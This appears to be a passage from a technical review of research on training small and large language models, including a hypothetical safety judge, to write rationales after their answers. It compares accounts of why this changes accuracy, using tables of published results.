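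This calculation assumes that a judge with a shortcut for verdicts also uses it for reasons. But a large network can represent a hybrid rule, which bases its verdicts on the word "bleach" and its reasons on chemistry. The hybrid's reasons are always correct, so it matches the correct rule on 98% of replies and the information falls back to 0.02. If the candidate rules include such a hybrid, the theory does not guarantee a saving. Answer-first training makes hybrids easy to learn, because the correct verdict is already in the context when the network trains on the reason. The e-SNLI model, which learned to write explanations with no gain in label accuracy, may have learned a hybrid rule.

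Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, offer a more general framework. Training looks for weights θ that are probable given the inputs X and the labels Y:

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ)

An explanation can serve as an extra target (part of Y), as an extra input (part of X), or as a prior, which changes p(θ) and so favours some weights over others before the labels are taken into account. The rationale loss uses explanations as targets, while Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko used highlighted phrases as a prior. In principle, one role can have the same effect as another. In a simple regression, for example, a teacher can move the estimated slope to any value by adding a single data point or by changing the prior. In practice, Hase and Bansal reported that four earlier studies with free-text explanations as targets, including e-SNLI, had found no gain in task accuracy.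 Distilling Step-by-Step reported larger gains two years later.

Their own experiments used explanations as inputs. Each example was a list of 20 integers, and the label depended on which of two integers appeared more often. Two code numbers at the start of the list determined which integers to compare. The language model RoBERTa got about 62% of new lists right after training on 5,000 lists, and 87% after training on 50,000. With only the 5,000 lists, it exceeded 98% when it could look up their explanations, which stated the integers to compare. So explanations can improve accuracy more than a tenfold increase in data, at least when the model can read them while answering. An answer-first judge cannot read its explanation before answering, so it has to store the same information in its weights.

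The experiments also exposed a problem for the feature account. When a relevant and an irrelevant pair of integers agreed on every training example, explanations did not make RoBERTa rely on the relevant pair. Even when the pairs were unrelated, an explanation succeeded only if it listed both pairs, not just the relevant one. Hase and Bansal point out that two more numbers at the end of a list of numbers do not look like an instruction. Explanations helped the model separate good features from misleading ones only if it could already interpret the explanations.

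They conclude with six conditions. Five concern looking up explanations, and the other is that the model can infer the relevant hidden information better from the input and explanation together than from the input alone. Larger models are better at interpreting explanations, but they also already know more of what an explanation would tell them, so it is hard to predict from this condition whether gains should grow or shrink with model size.

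The feature account would be less plausible if training on reasons shuffled among the examples improved verdicts as much as training on the correct reasons. It would also be less plausible if the judge's states held no more information about hazards after training on reasons than after training on labels. Researchers can measure that information with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from another network's states.

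### A stock reason and a specific one

According to the feature account, some correct reasons are more useful than others. Suppose one user asks for a stranger's home address and another for a forged prescription, and the correct answer to both is "refuse". If the reason is always "It is harmful", the network can predict it perfectly from "refuse" without using the request. Once the network has learned to do this, the loss on the reason is zero, and training on it teaches the network nothing more about requests.

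Now suppose the reasons are "It invades someone's privacy" and "It is fraud", and the two requests are equally common. A network that ignores the request can do no better than a probability of 0.5 for each, which costs one bit, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. To do better, it has to take that bit from the request. In general:

information from the input = H(reason | answer) − H(reason | answer, input)

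H is the entropy, the average uncertainty in bits about the reason, given whatever appears after the bar. The stock reason provides 0 − 0 = 0 bits, and the specific reason provides 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A random choice between two phrasings of the same reason would provide 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Learning the bit lowers the average loss, L_rationale, by only 0.035 in a 20-token reason, so a developer could easily miss it among ordinary variation in wording. It doesn't help with these two requests, since both get the same answer, but it does help when a new user asks for the address of a public library. A judge that has learned to refuse requests for addresses would treat this request like the one for the stranger's address, but learning to represent privacy lets a judge distinguish them. Even a network that has learned the bit may read it from the request only after writing "refuse", which would be another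 case of the hybrid rule.

Two methods for scoring free-text rationales address a related problem. *REV* (2022) points out that a rationale can predict the label perfectly while merely restating it, so it measures how much a rationale adds beyond a "vacuous" sentence that combines the input and the label. *RORA* (2024) treats a rationale as a mixture of content that leaks the label and content that does not. Both methods assess how well a reader could recover the answer from the rationale. For a rationale loss, it is more useful to ask how much of the input the network needs to predict the rationale once it has the answer.

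Carton and colleagues found that human rationales made of marked sentences vary widely in usefulness. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test, a model's accuracy rose from 68% on the full text to 74% when it saw only the marked sentences. But for about a quarter of the rationales, the model answered wrongly from the marked sentences, and in 27% of those cases it would have answered correctly from the full text. Training that weights all rationales equally therefore includes some that don't help the model, even if a person finds them sensible.

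### Preparing for the reason before the verdict

The preparation account depends on the attention route. If the judge will soon have to explain its verdict, it may work out part of the explanation at the answer position, where that work can also influence the verdict. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) proposes this as the reason models answer more accurately when asked to justify their answers afterwards.

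*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways a state can come to hold information that later words need. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. With breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

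Wu and colleagues separate the two with what they call myopic training, which stops the gradient of each prediction from reaching the states at earlier positions. A myopic model can still read those states, but training never adjusts them to help predict later words. If it does much worse than a normal model, the normal model probably relies on pre-caching.

The myopic network did much worse on an artificial task. At each position, the network received a random number x and usually had to return it, but sometimes had to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers instead. That sum is hard for a two-layer network to produce unless it has computed each sine in advance. When only 1% of positions required the sum, any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. The normally trained network computed the sines anyway and had a loss of 0.096. The myopic network had a loss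 of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always returning zero.

On ordinary text, the difference was small. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that could not see earlier tokens. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier tokens, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. In tests on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size.

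Later work gives a mixed picture. Rofin and colleagues trained very small models on children's stories and found a much larger gap, 2.53 against 3.29, so size cannot be the only factor. But in Gemma 2, a pretrained 2-billion-parameter model from Google, the features that mattered most for later positions contributed less than other features to predicting upcoming tokens, which again favours breadcrumbs. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the task matters. Models' states before the output mostly held information about the next few tokens when the task was to generate strings from a formal grammar, but also held a good deal about later positions when it was to find a path through a graph. A judge may therefore prepare more for a reason that takes several steps to work out than for one it can copy from the reply.

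Pre-caching would improve verdicts only if it included information that the verdict could use but that the labels were too few to teach. For instance, a network might compute at the answer position that the mixture gives off a gas, because the reason will depend on this, and "unsafe" is easy to infer from it. Pre-caching can also include information that is irrelevant to the next token, which takes up room in the state, but Wu and colleagues estimated that this worsened GPT-2's current predictions by only 0.02.

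The attention route cannot explain every reported gain. Distilling Step-by-Step trains the label and the rationale as separate tasks, so its gains must have come through the shared weights. Sin and colleagues applied the loss only to the justification after the answer. In 66 of 90 combinations of model and test, their trained models answered more accurately than the same models when only prompted to justify their answers. This improvement could have come through either route.

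Rofin and colleagues used two interventions that could separate the routes in a judge. One is to block the gradient through attention, and the other is to use a second set of weights for everything after the verdict's prediction:

| Gradient through attention | Same weights throughout | Separate weights for the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Both routes (ordinary training) | Attention route only |
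| Blocked | Shared-weight route only | Neither route |

In the bottom right cell, the rationale loss cannot affect the verdict, so the judge should perform exactly as well as it would with label-only training. If the gain remained after blocking the gradient through attention, that would be strong evidence against the preparation account.

### Extra words as a brake on overfitting

A thousand verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" contain at most a thousand bits, so a network with billions of weights can memorise them. Its training loss then approaches zero while its verdicts on new replies stop improving or get worse. A hundred-token reason for each reply is much harder to memorise. Training must also reduce the loss on those tokens, which limits how far the weights can move to fit individual labels. This is a form of regularisation, which means discouraging a model from fitting its training examples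 too closely.

According to the regularisation account, the content of the extra text hardly matters. Shuffled reasons, or even random words, should help about as much as real ones. The gain should be largest when labelled examples are few and training is long. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as stopping training earlier, should make a label-only judge just as accurate.

Camburu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues ran control experiments that used the input text as the extra target in place of the rationales. The results suggest that extra targets alone are not enough in general to explain the gain. In Xu and colleagues' results, regularisation could explain about a quarter of the gain for Llama-3.2-3B and none of it for Llama-3.1-8B, although the text without rationales was also shorter.

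A fairer test would match the number of extra tokens and tune the loss weight λ separately for real and shuffled reasons, because the loss on shuffled reasons stays high for longer and may need a smaller weight. If real reasons still led to better verdicts, regularisation could not be the whole explanation. Regularisation would also poorly explain any gain in a judge that showed no sign of overfitting when trained on labels alone.

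## Small models: the place and the content of the rationale

In 2024, two groups tested answer-first training on small student models. Both found that a rationale usually helped more after the answer than before it. One group also scrambled the rationales and removed parts of them to see which properties mattered. These tests can help show whether a rationale's content guides what the model learns or merely slows overfitting.

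### The same rationale in two places

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the teacher. It generated a rationale from each training question and its correct answer. These label-conditioned rationales averaged 36 tokens. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, with roughly one to three billion parameters each.

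All three question sets are multiple-choice. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge with five options per question, and OpenbookQA tests elementary science with four. QuaRel has two options and asks how one quantity affects another, such as whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would probably pitch a baseball faster.

Wadhwa and colleagues fine-tuned each student to write only the letter of the answer, the rationale and then the letter, or the letter and then the rationale. These are the accuracies in per cent:

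| Student | Question set | No rationale | Rationale before | Rationale after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | CommonsenseQA | 63.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| GPT-2 | OpenbookQA | 60.2 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 | QuaRel | 59.1 | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | CommonsenseQA | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| Phi-1.5 | OpenbookQA | 56.8 | 63.5 | 72.5 |
| Phi-1.5 | QuaRel | 76.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| Gemma-2B | CommonsenseQA | 68.5 | 70.6 | 72.6 |
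| Gemma-2B | OpenbookQA | 58.2 | 65.9 | 68.9 |
| Gemma-2B | QuaRel | 73.4 | 74.9 | 78.2 |

Answer-first training did best in all nine comparisons. On average, it added 8.3 points to label-only accuracy, and reason-first training added 5.0.

The comparison between the two orders is cleaner than the one in Distilling Step-by-Step, where the weight on the rationale changed along with the design. Here both orders contain the same tokens, so the effective weight on the rationale (λ) is the same. This weight is large, about 36 if the answer counts as one token.

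One reason for caution is that some of the reason-first rationales state the answer at the start. The paper's example about the baseball pitcher begins "The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength". A student model trained on such a text gives its answer before any reason, then repeats it at the end. Another example, about friction, starts with the reason, so the share of affected rationales is unclear. The reason-first condition therefore only partly tests reasoning before answering.

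The label-only baseline may also have been poorly tuned for the newer models. All the students trained with the same learning rate, and on OpenbookQA the much older GPT-2 did better than Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B in label-only training, which suggests that the settings suited those two badly. They also had their largest gains from answer-first training on OpenbookQA (15.7 and 10.8 points), and these gains might have been smaller against a better-tuned baseline.

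### Shuffled, masked and selected words

Wadhwa and colleagues then changed the rationales and retrained the students. The table gives the average change from label-only accuracy, in points, over the same nine combinations of student and question set:

| Text added to the answer | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full rationale | +5.0 | +8.3 |
| Full rationale, tokens shuffled | −32.2 | +7.1 |
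| 15 key tokens | – | +9.3 |
| 15 key tokens, shuffled | – | +8.9 |
| 15 words similar to the answer | – | 0.0 |

Shuffling the tokens within each rationale greatly reduced accuracy in reason-first training. Phi-1.5 fell from 70.8% to 19.4% on CommonsenseQA, about the level of guessing. On QuaRel, where guessing would get 50%, the three students scored between 20.5% and 45.3%. Students that always picked one of the two options would hardly do that badly, so they must often have failed to give a valid answer. A student trained this way has to write tokens in no predictable order before it answers. The low scores show how much this can disrupt the answer, but they are a poor measure of how much the student had relied on coherent reasoning.

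When the rationale came after the answer, shuffling its words lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. Accuracy fell in all nine cases, but about 85% of the gain from the rationale remained. Grammar and logical order therefore account for little of the benefit to these students. The safety judge would apparently learn almost as much from "gas off chlorine react bleach and to vinegar give" as from the proper sentence, if it came after "unsafe".

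However, each question's shuffled words still came from its own rationale, so shuffling removed the argument but kept the subject matter. A control that tests the regularisation account would give each question the rationale from a different question.

Wadhwa and colleagues removed the rationale's content by degrees, replacing between 10% and 90% of its tokens with a mask token. Masking up to about 20% lowered accuracy only slightly, whether the rationale came before or after the answer. With 60% masked, the reason-first students did worse than label-only students, and heavily masked rationales often led them to write mask tokens until they hit the length limit. The answer-first students kept some of their gain until more than 60% of the tokens were masked, then fell to the label-only level but not below it. The heavily masked targets were as long as the originals, so length alone does not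 help.

They used integrated gradients to find out which tokens mattered. This method gradually fades a text in from a blank input and adds up how strongly each token pushes the model towards its answer. They applied it to a GPT-2 model trained reason-first and kept the 15 highest-scoring tokens of each rationale. For the baseball question, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Students trained on the answer followed by these tokens did slightly better than those trained on the full rationales, and shuffling the tokens made little difference. Randomly masking 60% of a 36-token rationale also leaves about 15 tokens, but most of the gain was lost at that level of masking, so the choice of tokens evidently matters a good deal.

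The extra point gained by selecting key tokens may not be due to better content. Cutting a rationale from 36 tokens to 15 also cuts the effective λ from about 36 to about 15. A student trained on the full rationale with a smaller weight might have gained as much.

Training on words chosen by crowdworkers improved accuracy less than training on tokens selected using gradients. In about 2,000 QuaRel examples, crowdworkers marked up to 15 words per rationale, looking for the smallest set needed to answer the question. Training on their words raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points over label-only training, compared with 7.9 points for the gradient-selected tokens on the same question set. The crowdworkers marked 59% of the gradient-selected tokens, and 73% of the words they marked were among those tokens. Their rationales were therefore also shorter, at about 12 words compared with 15.

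The last row of the table shows the effect of adding words with no connection to the question. Wadhwa and colleagues used the 15 words closest in meaning to the correct answer according to Word2Vec, an older method that represents each word by the words that appear near it. Adding them did not improve accuracy. This fits the feature account well, because the 15 words depend only on the answer. A student can predict them without using the question again, just as it can predict "It is harmful" after every refusal.

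For the same reason, the result is weaker evidence against regularisation than it looks. Once the student has learned which words go with which answer, the loss on those words drops towards zero, and training on them no longer constrains the weights. Key tokens taken from a different question's rationale would be a stricter test of regularisation, because they would stay difficult to predict.

### Filler tokens and early confidence

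A rationale before the answer also gives the network more positions at which to compute before it answers. To measure this effect, Wadhwa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write a fixed number of identical meaningless tokens before the answer. Accuracy rose with up to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and eventually fell. It never reached the accuracy of reason-first training with real rationales. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the reason-first gain, but it cannot explain any of the answer-first gain, because in that case the model writes the answer before the rationale.

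They also examined how early in GPT-2's processing the answer emerges. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and a tool called the tuned lens estimates from any layer's internal state what the model would predict if it stopped there. The comparison covered only questions that the label-only, reason-first and answer-first models all answered correctly. In 80% of these cases, the answer-first model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.6 from layer 32 onwards. The reason-first model passed 0.6 only at about layer 39, and the label-only model at layer 44.

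This is direct evidence that training on later words changed the computation before the answer, but weaker evidence that the model has better reasons for its answers. A model that had become more confident about everything would show the same pattern, and leaving out the wrong answers hides that overconfidence. If the answer-first model also settles on its wrong answers by layer 32, its early confidence is little evidence of better judgement.

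### Twelve datasets with GPT2-Large and T5-Large

Chen and colleagues call answer-first training post-thinking. Their main experiment covers 12 datasets and two students, GPT2-Large and T5-Large, with a little under 800 million parameters each. The teacher, gpt-3.5-turbo, had to explain step by step why the given answer was correct. Six of the datasets are arithmetic (the first six in the table), and the others cover dates, tracking objects as they change hands, manipulating symbols, and common sense. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

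| Dataset | GPT2: labels only | GPT2: reason first | GPT2: answer first | T5: labels only | T5: reason first | T5: answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 12.5 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| AddSub | 16.8 | 14.3 | 16.0 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| MultiArith | 22.2 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.1 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| AQuA | 29.9 | 29.5 | 31.1 | 27.6 | 15.7 | 28.7 |
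| SVAMP | 8.3 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Date Understanding | 62.2 | 36.0 | 67.6 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Shuffled Objects | 38.2 | 39.1 | 42.7 | 40.0 | 40.9 | 38.7 |
| Last Letter | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 31.3 | 21.3 | 28.0 |
| Coin Flip | 98.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CommonsenseQA | 52.7 | 35.0 | 56.4 | 69.5 | 49.6 | 70.6 |
| StrategyQA | 63.3 | 63.6 | 63.9 | 63.5 | 58.2 | 64.9 |

With GPT2-Large, answer-first training beat label-only training on ten datasets, tied on SVAMP and lost on AddSub, for an average gain of 1.8 points. With T5-Large, answer-first training won on six datasets, tied on two and lost on four, for an average loss of 0.2 points. Many of these differences are small enough that they could be noise. The percentages imply test sets of 111 questions for Date Understanding and 150 for Last Letter, so GPT2-Large's 5.4-point gain on Date Understanding is six questions,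 and T5-Large's 3.3-point loss on Last Letter is five. The most convincing gain is GPT2-Large's on CommonsenseQA, where it answered 46 more of the 1,221 questions correctly.

Results on CommonsenseQA can also be roughly compared across papers. Answer-first training added 7.8 points for the GPT-2 model of Wadhwa and colleagues, 3.8 for GPT2-Large and 1.1 for T5-Large. The smaller T5 model in Distilling Step-by-Step also gained 1.1 points, but it learned the reasons as a separate task. T5-Large had a much better label-only score than GPT2-Large, so it may have had less to learn from the rationales.

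Answer-first training has a much clearer lead over reason-first training, with higher scores on nine of the 12 datasets for each student. But the two papers' results differ on how reason-first training compares with label-only training. It always helped the students of Wadhwa and colleagues, while in the table above it lowered CommonsenseQA scores by 17.7 points for GPT2-Large and 19.9 for T5-Large. This may be because Chen and colleagues allowed rationales of up to 300 tokens, and a weak student has many chances to go wrong in a long rationale before it answers. They also blame the student's weakness, noting that their reason-first student paid attention mostly to its own rationale when answering and much less to the question.

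Reason-first training beat answer-first training on some arithmetic datasets, by two to five questions on GSM8K with both students and on SVAMP with GPT2-Large. No student got even 10% right on either dataset, so these margins mean very little. Writing the steps first should still help on problems with several steps, because the student can use each intermediate result in the next step.

Chen and colleagues therefore added a module that decides which order to use for each question. To train it, they fine-tuned one model in each order and labelled each training question with the order that gave the lower loss. The combined system did at least as well as either order alone on every dataset, although the module also gave it extra parameters. On StrategyQA, it answered "Is Christmas celebrated during winter?" directly but reasoned first about whether a hundred thousand lolcats would fit on a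 first-generation iPhone. It also reasoned first about "Does ontology require a scalpel?", so its choices do not always match what people find difficult.

### Whether the rationale amplifies errors

Chen and colleagues explain the gain from putting the answer first by describing the rationale as an error amplifier. A student model that answers wrongly will then justify that answer, so its rationale will be further from the teacher's than if it had answered correctly. This raises the loss on that question, so training concentrates on hard questions.

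After training, student models do defend their wrong answers. In one of the paper's examples, the student decides that Nicole Kidman would be a poor choice to play Psylocke and gives the false reason that Psylocke is male. Teacher forcing prevents this during training, because the rationale always follows the correct answer. A safety judge that leans towards "safe" therefore has no opportunity during training to defend a wrong "safe" verdict.

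Chen and colleagues plot GPT2-Large's loss on StrategyQA during training, with one curve for questions it answers correctly and another for those it answers incorrectly. The curves stay close together in reason-first training but move apart in answer-first training, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence of the amplifier.

If the plotted loss includes the answer token, though, a gap is almost inevitable. When the student gets a yes-or-no question wrong, it has given the correct word a probability below about 0.5, so the loss on that word is above 0.69. The gap widens as the student becomes more confident. If it gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.95, the loss is 0.05 when that answer is right and 3.0 when it is wrong. Reason-first training hides this difference because the teacher's rationale comes before the answer and usually reveals it. The student only goes wrong later,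 when it has to write its own rationale.

This probably does not account for the whole gap, since averaging over a rationale of 100 tokens would shrink a difference of 3 to about 0.03. Another possible cause is missing knowledge, because a student that lacks a fact will tend to get the answer wrong and also assign low probability to the teacher's statement of that fact. But that should produce a gap in reason-first training too. Plotting the rationale loss alone would help separate these explanations.

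A weaker version of the argument is compatible with teacher forcing. If a judge is biased towards "safe", its internal state at the answer position may reflect that bias and lead it to give "chlorine" too low a probability, even though "unsafe" is in the text. The loss on "chlorine" would then correct the bias through attention, so blocking the gradient there should remove much of the benefit.

Even then, the rationale would add to an effect that label-only training already has, since that training pushes harder on the correct answer when its probability is lower. A loss that multiplied the answer and rationale terms would amplify errors more literally, because the answer's loss would set the weight on the rationale. Chen and colleagues print an objective that multiplies two logarithms, but maximising that product would reward low probabilities, so it is presumably a misprint for their sum.

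The shuffling results also show that the amplifier can explain little of the gain. Shuffled words make no argument that a student model could twist to fit a wrong answer, yet Wadhwa and colleagues' student models kept 7.1 of their 8.3-point gain when trained on them.

### Reasons that lead a larger student astray

The student models used in 2024 were too weak to show what reason-first training can do for arithmetic. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B, which is about nine times the size of GPT2-Large, on 18 datasets with 20,000 examples each. Compared with label-only training, reason-first training raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four arithmetic datasets, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets, mostly classification and language-understanding tasks. The teacher, GPT-3.5, wrote the rationales without being given the answers,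 and the training set included only rationales that ended in the correct answer.

To find the cause of the losses, the researchers replaced each rationale with a blank sequence of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the label-only level, so the losses came from the content of the rationales, not from the format or the extra computation. They then collected 100 questions that only the label-only model got right. The reason-first model had written an illogical rationale for 57 of them, reasoned sensibly about something irrelevant in another 18, and only restated the question in 23. For example, one task asks what kind of thing a question is about. Given "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?", the model noted that the question was about a position and chose "entity", but the correct category was "human beings".

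In these failures, the model writes a bad reason and then follows it. A model that answers first cannot fail in that way, but it also loses the 40 points on arithmetic.

The effect depended strongly on how hard the task was. Zhu and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the gain from reason-first training to label-only accuracy. Their printed formula has a positive slope, but their text and plot both say that gains shrink as accuracy rises. With the sign corrected, it reads:

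gain in accuracy ≈ 0.673 − 0.803 × label-only accuracy

The gain reaches zero at a label-only accuracy of about 84%, based on a line drawn from one model and 18 datasets. A simple safety judge could easily have a label-only accuracy close to that. For such a judge, writing the reason first might well do nothing or make the verdicts worse, which makes an answer-first design more attractive. But the study compared reason-first training with label-only training, so it cannot show that answer-first training would have improved the verdicts.

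### Vision tasks where the rationale did harm

Answer-first training can also do worse than training on labels alone. Sin and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which this happened on vision tasks.

In *Aux-Think*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to follow written directions through simulated buildings. At each step, the model sees the directions, the current view and eight earlier frames, and chooses an action such as "turn right 15 degrees". A 72-billion-parameter teacher model wrote a rationale for each of about 320,000 steps. The researchers trained one version of the model to output only the action, one to reason first, and one to act first and explain afterwards. Both versions trained with rationales reached their destinations significantly less often than the action-only version.

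Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a mismatch between training and use. The model learns to reason only along ideal routes, so when it strays, its reasoning becomes unreliable, it makes a wrong move, and its situation gets worse.

That is plausible for the reason-first model but not for the answer-first one, where a confused explanation comes too late to affect the action before it. It cannot affect the next action either, because the model's input includes earlier images but not earlier explanations. The harm must come from what training did to the weights, or from how the model prepares for the explanation it is about to give. Wang and colleagues suggest the latter, arguing that the need to explain takes up capacity or shifts attention while the model is choosing the action. This is the preparation account, except that preparing to explain makes the answer worse instead of better.

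They also varied the weight on the rationale. A balanced weight helped modestly, and the best value depended on the order. The long rationale may therefore have crowded out the short action to some extent, but the small improvement suggests that this was not the main problem.

The same rationales did help when the model learned to write them as a separate task. The method the paper recommends uses one prompt for the action and another for the reasoning, much like Distilling Step-by-Step, and in use the model only predicts actions. This version did better than the one trained without reasoning. It also learned a third task, reconstructing the directions from the images, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that the rationales contained something useful, and that the harm came from having to produce them straight after the action.

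Chen and colleagues found the reverse with text, where a single answer-first sequence mostly beat separate tasks. Navigation may magnify a small loss of accuracy that would hardly show on a question set. Suppose a route takes 50 steps and a single mistake means failure. A model that is right 98% of the time at each step completes 36% of routes, and one that is right 97% of the time completes only 22%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but errors still accumulate. They do not accumulate in this way for a judge that gives one verdict on each reply.

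The other study, *Think or Not Think* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), instead used reinforcement learning to fine-tune models on image classification. In this method, the model produces its own output and gets a reward when the answer is correct. The study also trained models without any thinking, rewarding only a match with the correct label. The conference version, *To Think or Not To Think*, calls this No-Thinking-RFT (RFT stands for reinforcement fine-tuning). In this kind of training, the words after the answer have no teacher's rationale to match, and they are rewarded or penalised according to an answer they could not influence. A poor result for answer-first training here is therefore weak evidence about training with a loss on written rationales.

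More recent vision research mostly asks whether models should reason before answering at all. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) reports that long written reasoning lowers accuracy when a model must tell similar categories apart, both with and without fine-tuning. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) by default trains models to answer without reasoning first, and cites evidence that this especially suits smaller models. These results may carry over poorly to judges of text, because describing a picture in words can lose the detail that separates two species of bird, whereas written replies are already in words.

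### How far the 2024 results still apply

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the other students used in 2024 are also far behind current models of similar size. A modern student with 4 billion parameters starts with much more knowledge, so a rationale may add less to what it knows. It may also make better use of a coherent argument than GPT-2 could. Either difference could change the shuffling result.

The closest follow-ups cover only parts of the original experiments. Xu and colleagues trained classifier heads, and Tang and colleagues trained a web-page judge, both with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In both cases, rationales that the label could not depend on improved accuracy. The gains ranged from about half a point to four points at the best λ for each model, mostly well below the 8.3 points that Wadhwa and colleagues reported. Sin and colleagues trained models with 4 to 70 billion parameters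 on justifications after the answer, but applied no loss to the answer itself.

Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TLRD*, show that the rationale's content still matters a great deal to students with 8 to 12 billion parameters, at least when the reason comes before the answer. The students had to classify rows of tabular data, such as loan applications. In one condition, the teacher saw the correct label and explained it freely. In another, it also saw statistics for the whole dataset and similar past cases, and had to use them according to a fixed scheme. The students saw only the row in both conditions. When the task was to guess people's occupations from dating profiles, the second kind of rationale raised Gemma 3-12B's score from 44.8 to 56.1 on a 0–100 scale that weights all classes equally.

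Giving the teacher the extra evidence without the scheme worked less reliably. On an income-prediction task, it lowered the same student's score from 63.2 to 57.7. The teacher began writing explanations that mainly reported how similar past cases were labelled. A student that cannot see those cases learns little from being told that they support the label. This resembles the failure of the Word2Vec words, although these explanations were fluent.

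No one appears to have published a repeat of the shuffling and key-word tests with an answer-first student of this size. A repeat should include rationales swapped between questions, which the 2024 experiments lacked, and tune λ separately for the full rationales and the key words. If swapped rationales helped a modern student as much as correctly matched ones, that would be strong evidence against the feature account.

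## Larger models told or trained to justify after answering

Large pretrained models can answer first and then justify the answer without further training, if the prompt includes worked examples or a single instruction to do so. Researchers tested worked examples in 2022, with mixed results. In 2026, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria tested the instruction on 13 models, then trained ten of those models on their own justifications.

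### Explanations after the answers in worked examples

The early evidence comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Wang and colleagues gave models a few solved examples, typically eight, followed by a new question. The models did much better when the examples included reasoning before the answer, but the researchers suspected that the reasoning might only be helping the models recall relevant knowledge. If so, reasoning placed after the answer should help just as much.

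Prompting larger models with examples that gave the reasoning after the answer did little to improve their accuracy. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, solved 6.5% of the school word problems in GSM8K when the examples in its prompt had no reasoning, 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer, and 14.3% when it came before. Across nine tasks, all but one run on LaMDA, reasoning after the answer raised accuracy on five and lowered it on four, with an average change of 0.1 points.

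Lampinen and colleagues (2022) had more success than Wei and colleagues with explanations after the answers. According to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), the explanations could improve accuracy, but the benefit depended on the size of the model and the quality of the explanations. The benefit grew when the researchers used validation data to tailor the explanations to the task. Wei and colleagues did not tailor theirs this way, which may explain part of the difference.

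*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) tested four models on three tasks, with 250 questions per task. Explaining after answering raised accuracy in five of the 12 model-task combinations and lowered it in seven. The strongest model, text-davinci-002, had the largest gain, 9.1 points, on artificial puzzles about who spends time with whom. Its accuracy hardly changed on the other two tasks, and it did better on all three when it explained before answering.

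In these experiments, the model reads the explanations in the solved examples before it answers the new question, so those explanations can influence its answer directly, unlike the explanation it writes afterwards.

### One added instruction on 13 models

Sin and colleagues kept the worked examples the same and changed only the end of the prompt. The direct version ended "State the final answer immediately." The other version added "and justify your answer" to that sentence. They switched off the thinking mode of models that had one, and had every model output its most likely token at each step.

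Ten of the models were open ones from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The other three were Gemini-2.5-Flash, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini. The tests included three levels of an American school mathematics competition (AMC 8, 10 and 12) and two rounds of the harder Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). GPQA asks graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard collects reasoning tasks. The table averages over the 13 models:

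| Test | Direct accuracy (%) | Gain from the instruction (points) | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 8 | 20.4 | 4.0 | 13 |
| AMC 10 | 17.1 | 2.9 | 13 |
| AMC 12 | 12.2 | 2.1 | 11 |
| HMMT February | 5.6 | 1.0 | 10 |
| HMMT November | 6.6 | 1.0 | 12 |
| GSM8K | 33.4 | 0.2 | 8 |
| GPQA | 40.2 | 4.3 | 11 |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.7 | 1.7 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 59.6 | 1.8 | 11 |

Accuracy rose in 99 of the 117 combinations of model and test (84.62%), fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The mean relative improvement was 15.57%, but the mean absolute gain was only 2.1 percentage points. The relative figure is high because models that have to answer competition problems immediately get very few right. On the February HMMT problems, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.44% to 2.88%, a relative gain of 100% from about six more correct answers out of 416.

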